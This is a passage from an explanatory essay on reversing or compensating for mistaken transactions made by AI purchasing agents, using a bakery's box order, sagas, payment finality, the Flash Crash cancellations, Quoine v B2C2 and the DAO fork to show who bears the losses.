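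A participant that has said yes can get stuck if the coordinator crashes before announcing the decision. The factory, for example, can't start printing, because the bakery may have said no, and it can't release the press, because the coordinator may already have told the bakery to pay. It has to keep the press idle until the coordinator returns or the bakery reveals what it was told. Companies accept this risk between their own databases, where one team can repair the coordinator. A factory has less reason to let a breakdown at another firm tie up its machines.

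Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an approach that avoids this waiting in *Sagas* (1987). A saga divides a long transaction into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a *compensating action* that offsets it. The cake-box order could look like this:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the press | Release the press |
| 2. Order the cardboard | Cancel the cardboard order |
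| 3. Take the payment | Refund the payment |

If step 3 fails, the software works backward, canceling the cardboard and then releasing the press. Nobody has to hold anything while waiting for a coordinator.

Compensating actions don't restore everything to how it was. The factory may have turned away another customer while the press was reserved, and releasing the press doesn't bring that customer back. Compensating actions can also fail, as Wang and colleagues note. For example, once the mill has cut the cardboard to size, canceling the order no longer returns it to stock. A firm can reduce this risk by leaving the step that is hardest to undo until last.

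Several agent systems from 2026 build on these ideas. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) treats an agent's work as a transaction. If a check fails, the software undoes the effects or compensates for them. Sun, Wang and Li built it for data analysis, and they acknowledge that outside services often don't support transactions. Planarian records a compensating action for each change it makes on a remote service and runs those actions during a rollback. Wang and colleagues compared Planarian, Cordon and five other designs, and found that once an action has reached an outside service, all seven depend on what that service allows.

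Cordon's 4.17 milliseconds is therefore the time it takes to discard a private copy that the bakery controls. The press reservation is in the factory's database, and the cardboard order is in the mill's. To undo those just as quickly, the bakery's software would need permission to change the other companies' records, and they have good reason to refuse. Chen and colleagues claim guarantees only for actions inside Cordon. For a message that has already left, Cordon keeps the information that people need to investigate it or compensate for it.

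Between firms, a compensating action is again a request. The factory may agree to release the press for free at 2:05 p.m., charge a fee at 4 p.m. and refuse once it has started printing. The bakery can improve its position by agreeing in advance on how long it may cancel, what fee it would owe, and which message counts as a cancellation. Its agent could then cancel within seconds, if the manager has left it the authority to do so.

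## Reversing transactions after the fact

If the bakery discovers its mistake after the deal has gone through, it can still ask for a refund, dispute the payment or go to court. Each option lengthens H, the time until people can no longer undo the harm at acceptable cost. How much time it adds depends on what changed hands.

| What changed hands | Who can undo it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The buyer's bank, for reasons that the card network accepts | Usually about 120 days |
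| Ordinary US bank transfer (ACH) | The sender, for a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient | Five banking days |
| Instant payment | The recipient, by sending the money back | As long as the recipient is willing |
| Shares on a US exchange | The exchange, if the price was clearly wrong | Usually the same day |
| Stablecoin | The recipient, by sending it back | As long as the recipient is willing |
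| Shipped goods | The seller, by accepting a return; the buyer, if the goods don't match the order | A reasonable time after delivery |
| Disclosed data | Nobody | No time at all |

The 120 days for cards help only if the buyer has grounds to dispute the charge, such as fraud, a missing delivery or goods that differ from the order. If the factory delivers exactly the 20,000 boxes that the bakery's agent ordered, none of these grounds clearly applies.

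USDC's issuer, Circle, can freeze the recipient's address, but that does not return the money to the payer. Data transfers are the hardest to reverse. If the bakery's agent sends a customer list to a stranger, the stranger can promise to delete it, but the bakery cannot check that no copy remains.

### Why payment systems want finality

*Settlement finality* is the point after which a payment or transfer is legally or technically irrevocable. Suppose bank A pays bank B $10 million at 10:00, and B uses the money to pay bank C at 10:05. At noon A goes bankrupt. If a court could cancel A's payment, B would be short $10 million, and C might worry about B. In some European countries, a bankruptcy order used to take effect from the previous midnight, so it could undo payments made that morning. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects payments in the main payment and securities systems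 against this.

Finality also helps ordinary sellers. The box factory can start printing as soon as it has a final payment, but it may want to wait if the payment could be reversed.

The recipient of a final payment may still have to return the money. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon and accidentally sent them almost $900 million. Some lenders kept about $500 million. A trial judge ruled for the lenders in 2021, and an appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022. The payment system never reversed the transfers, but the law gave Citibank a claim to a new payment in the other direction. Pursuing such a claim for two years would not make sense for a purchase of a few thousand dollars.

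### The canceled trades of 2010

After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges canceled trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those before the plunge. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports 20,761 canceled trades in 326 securities. About 70% of these securities were exchange-traded funds, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The exchanges could cancel the trades because they knew both sides of each one, and because shares then took three business days to settle.

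The 60% cut-off treated nearly identical sellers very differently. For a share that traded at $60 before the crash, the cut-off was $24. If the price soon recovered, an investor who had sold at $23.90 got the share back and lost nothing, while one who had sold at $24.10 was left about $36 worse off. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many more trades at very low prices stood. Procter & Gamble's shares, for instance, fell 36% at their lowest point, so no one who sold them in the panic had the trade cancelled.

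The exchanges chose the 60% figure that day. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), an order approving new rules, explains that the old ones set minimum deviations, such as 10% when five or more securities were involved, but let the exchanges pick a higher number. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that choosing the percentage delayed the announcement.

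One argument for a high cut-off is that an investor who buys after a 30% fall helps to stop the fall, and might not do so again if the exchange later cancels the purchase. But traders could not plan around a cut-off that nobody knew beforehand. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro wanted to give them "certainty in advance as to which trades will be broken" (SEC, 2010). The new rules fixed the cut-off at 30% for events involving at least 20 securities and 10% for those involving five to 19. For a single stock in which trading had been paused, it was 3%, 5% or 10%, depending on the stock's price.

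Fixed numbers still leave a sharp cutoff that traders could exploit. One commenter warned the SEC that a trader could push one more stock into the event and so move all the others from the 10% rule to the 30% rule.

Canceling trades also hurt people who had already traded again. Suppose a trader bought the $60 share at $20 and sold it a minute later at $45. The exchange cancels the purchase, which was 67% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was 25% below. The trader now has to deliver a share they don't own, and buying one at $60 turns a $25 profit into a $15 loss.

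Four commenters therefore asked the exchanges to correct the prices of bad trades instead of cancelling them. If the exchange had raised the $20 purchase to $24, the trader would have kept the share and a profit of $21. This would also have removed the jump at the cut-off, because the investor who sold at $23.90 would have received $24. But sellers would have recovered very little unless the exchange had moved prices much closer to $60.

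### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a reversal that was technically easy but broke a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made most of the standing offers to buy and sell there. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new offers, and over six days the market for trading ether against bitcoin nearly emptied of offers.

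Two customers were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. With so few offers left, Quoine's software flagged them as possibly unable to repay and bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from a program run by B2C2, a trading firm. The program normally based its prices on other traders' offers. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, in case there were too few offers. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

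Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades in its own ledger. But under its terms of use, a filled order was irreversible. A risk notice on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge found that the notice was not part of the contract. The appeal judges agreed that nothing in the contract gave Quoine a right to cancel.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a mistake by one side can make a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side knows about it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place.

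The majority reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer set it to do. They therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had tried to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he had thought trades at that price unlikely and had not considered in detail what might cause them. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

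Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The answer seemed obvious to him, because Boonen himself had e-mailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought that people who use computers do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the trial judge refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin because its price had since risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 could seek damages instead.

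The majority's test fits language-model agents poorly. Boonen typed in the price himself, but the operator of a negotiating agent may never have considered the price its agent offers. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. The majority also counted as knowledge anything that the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract was formed. An operator that watches its agent closely may therefore lose a windfall that a less careful operator could keep, although a court can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

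Mance's test would make more mistakes reversible, but it works best when there is a market price for comparison. A price 250 times the market rate is obviously wrong, whereas an order for 20,000 boxes might come from a bakery that is expanding.

### The DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 it raised ether worth about $150 million. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund. The program's rules blocked withdrawals from any new offshoot for about four weeks. This gave Ethereum's developers and users time to argue about what to do, though the waiting period wasn't designed to stop thieves.

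They first considered a change to freeze the money, but dropped it after researchers found that it would expose the network to attacks. On 20 July most of the network adopted new software that moved the ether to a program from which the fund's investors could withdraw it. This was a *fork*, a change of rules after which computers on the old and new software no longer agree on who owns what. Other transactions stayed in place because the stolen ether was still unspent in known accounts.

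Opponents argued that a blockchain whose users can vote to take back a payment is not irreversible. Some continued running the old software, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money. In a vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% supported the fork, but the owners of most ether did not take part.

The case shows that people can reverse even a blockchain transfer if the loss is large, the money stays where it was sent and enough of them agree. That is little help to the buyer in a $900 dispute. An x402 payment also has no four-week wait, so the seller can spend the money before the buyer notices a problem.

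### The law on automated contracts

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, makes clear that two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed it. Its section on errors helps in two situations:

- The parties agreed on a security procedure to catch errors, and only one of them used it. If the procedure would have caught the error, the party that used it can avoid the effects.
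- A person made an error while dealing with another party's program, and the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. The person can avoid the effects by promptly reporting the error, returning what arrived and not having benefited from it.

A clerk who typed an extra zero into the box factory's ordering system might qualify under the second rule, but the bakery's agent probably would not, because no person made the error. The first rule is more promising. If the two firms had agreed to confirm the quantity in single boxes, and only the bakery's agent did so, the bakery could avoid the effect of an error that the factory's confirmation would have caught. In other cases, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

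UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under an optional provision, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. This test looks closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, since it does not depend on what a programmer intended. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

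Rules for AI agents' purchases are still at an early stage. In June 2026, Breeden listed disputes and liability for agents' mistaken payments among the biggest open questions, and the UK Treasury planned a consultation on how payment rules should adapt. EU rules that apply from December 2026 treat software as a product and can make its maker liable for defects. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a bad purchase.

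### Who pays when a chain breaks

Undoing one deal in a chain does not undo the others. If a bakery's order for boxes is void, the box factory still owes the paper mill for the cardboard, because that is a separate contract.

Say the bakery needs 2,000 of the 20,000 boxes. The other 18,000 cost $7,740 and are worthless to anyone else. For those boxes, the factory has bought $2,700 of cardboard from the mill and would spend another $2,000 on printing. The cardboard cost the mill $1,800 to make, but the mill has already cut it, so it is worth only $400 as scrap.

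| Rule | Bakery | Box factory | Mill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders stand, and the factory prints the boxes | −$7,740 | +$3,040 | +$900 |
| The bakery's order is void, the cardboard order stands | $0 | −$2,300 | +$900 |
| Both orders are void | $0 | $0 | −$1,400 |
| The bakery cancels and covers the factory's loss | −$2,300 | $0 | +$900 |
| The bakery cancels and also pays the factory's lost profit | −$5,340 | +$3,040 | +$900 |

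The losses in each of the last four rows add up to $1,400, the value the mill destroyed by cutting the cardboard. No legal rule can recover that value, and the choice between the four only decides who pays. Printing the boxes raises the total loss to $3,800, so it is worth stopping the factory even when it is too late to save the cardboard.

In the second row, the box factory bears the loss, though it did nothing wrong and could not see the manager's request for 2,000 boxes. The fourth row seems fairest, since the bakery chose the agent and could have limited its orders. That outcome also gives the factory no reason to keep printing once it knows of the mistake. But a court that upholds the order is more likely to award the lost profit too, as in the last row, unless the contract sets a lower fee.

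Another problem arises when the buyer has already resold the goods. Suppose an agent mistakenly sells a $10,000 machine for $100, and the buyer resells it to a workshop for $9,500. In English law and systems based on it, the outcome can depend on whether the first sale was void or only voidable, meaning valid until someone sets it aside. If it was void, the workshop generally has to return the machine and try to recover its $9,500 from the reseller. If it was voidable and the workshop bought in good faith before anyone set it aside, the workshop keeps the machine and the first seller has to pursue the reseller. If the reseller has disappeared, an innocent firm, either the workshop or the first seller, bears the loss.

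In the Quoine case, Mance considered what would have happened if B2C2's program had resold the bitcoin at a normal price to someone who knew nothing of the mistake. A court could then have refused to undo the original trades. Agents that resell within minutes would often prevent reversal in this way before anyone noticed the mistake.

### What reversal costs

A company that can cancel orders for free has less reason to check them. Suppose a review costs the bakery $5 per order and would catch a mistake in one order out of 200, and each mistake costs the bakery $2,300. The review then saves $11.50 per order on average, so it is worth doing. If the bakery can cancel without paying, the review saves it nothing, and the same mistakes cost the factory an average of $11.50 per order instead.

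Buyers may also invent mistakes. If a bakery's agent agrees to pay $10,000 for flour and the price falls to $9,000 before delivery, the bakery may claim that the agent misread its instructions. The seller would find this hard to disprove, because the buyer holds the agent's logs and running the same model again may give a different answer. Sellers already face similar fraud from customers who falsely tell their bank that a parcel never arrived.

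When buyers can reverse a transaction, honest sellers can't be sure a sale will stand. If buyers cancel 2% of orders and each cancellation costs a factory $500, the factory has to add about $10 to the price of every order. It may also wait to buy materials until the buyer can no longer cancel, which delays every delivery. The effect can be worse in financial markets. Commenters told the SEC that after a disruption, when trading is most needed, some traders hold back until they know which of their trades will stand.

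### Alternatives to cancellation

**Cooling-off periods.** Consumers in the EU can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the parties don't have to settle whether there was a mistake. Since June 2026, online sellers have had to provide a button for withdrawing. The right does not cover firms or goods made to the customer's specifications, so the bakery's order for printed boxes is excluded for both reasons. Two firms could agree on a shorter period in their contract, such as a four-hour hold before the factory buys materials.

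An **escrow** service, run by a third party, can hold the bakery's money until the boxes arrive. This protects the bakery against a seller that never delivers and the factory against a buyer that cannot pay. It does not help if the agent misreads a quantity, because the factory would deliver what the agent ordered and the service would release the money. Escrow is also too expensive for a two-cent data request, unless software can do it almost for free.

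**Insurance.** If one order in 1,000 causes a loss of $2,300, a firm that places 1,000 orders a year can expect to lose $2,300 a year. An insurer can cover this for somewhat more than that amount if the firms it insures have their losses at different times. But firms whose agents share a model may have them at the same time. A faulty update that caused one such loss at each of 10,000 insured firms would cost the insurer $23 million in a day. Insurers can limit this risk by capping payouts or by not insuring too many firms that use the same model. Insured firms also have less reason to check their agents' orders, but insurers can restore some of it by requiring spending limits and approval steps.

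**Compensation.** A payment can stay final while somebody else covers the loss. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending an instant payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Recipients of honest payments don't have to fear a reversal. But the scheme only covers fraud against consumers, charities and very small firms, so it wouldn't reimburse a bakery chain whose own agent ordered too many boxes.
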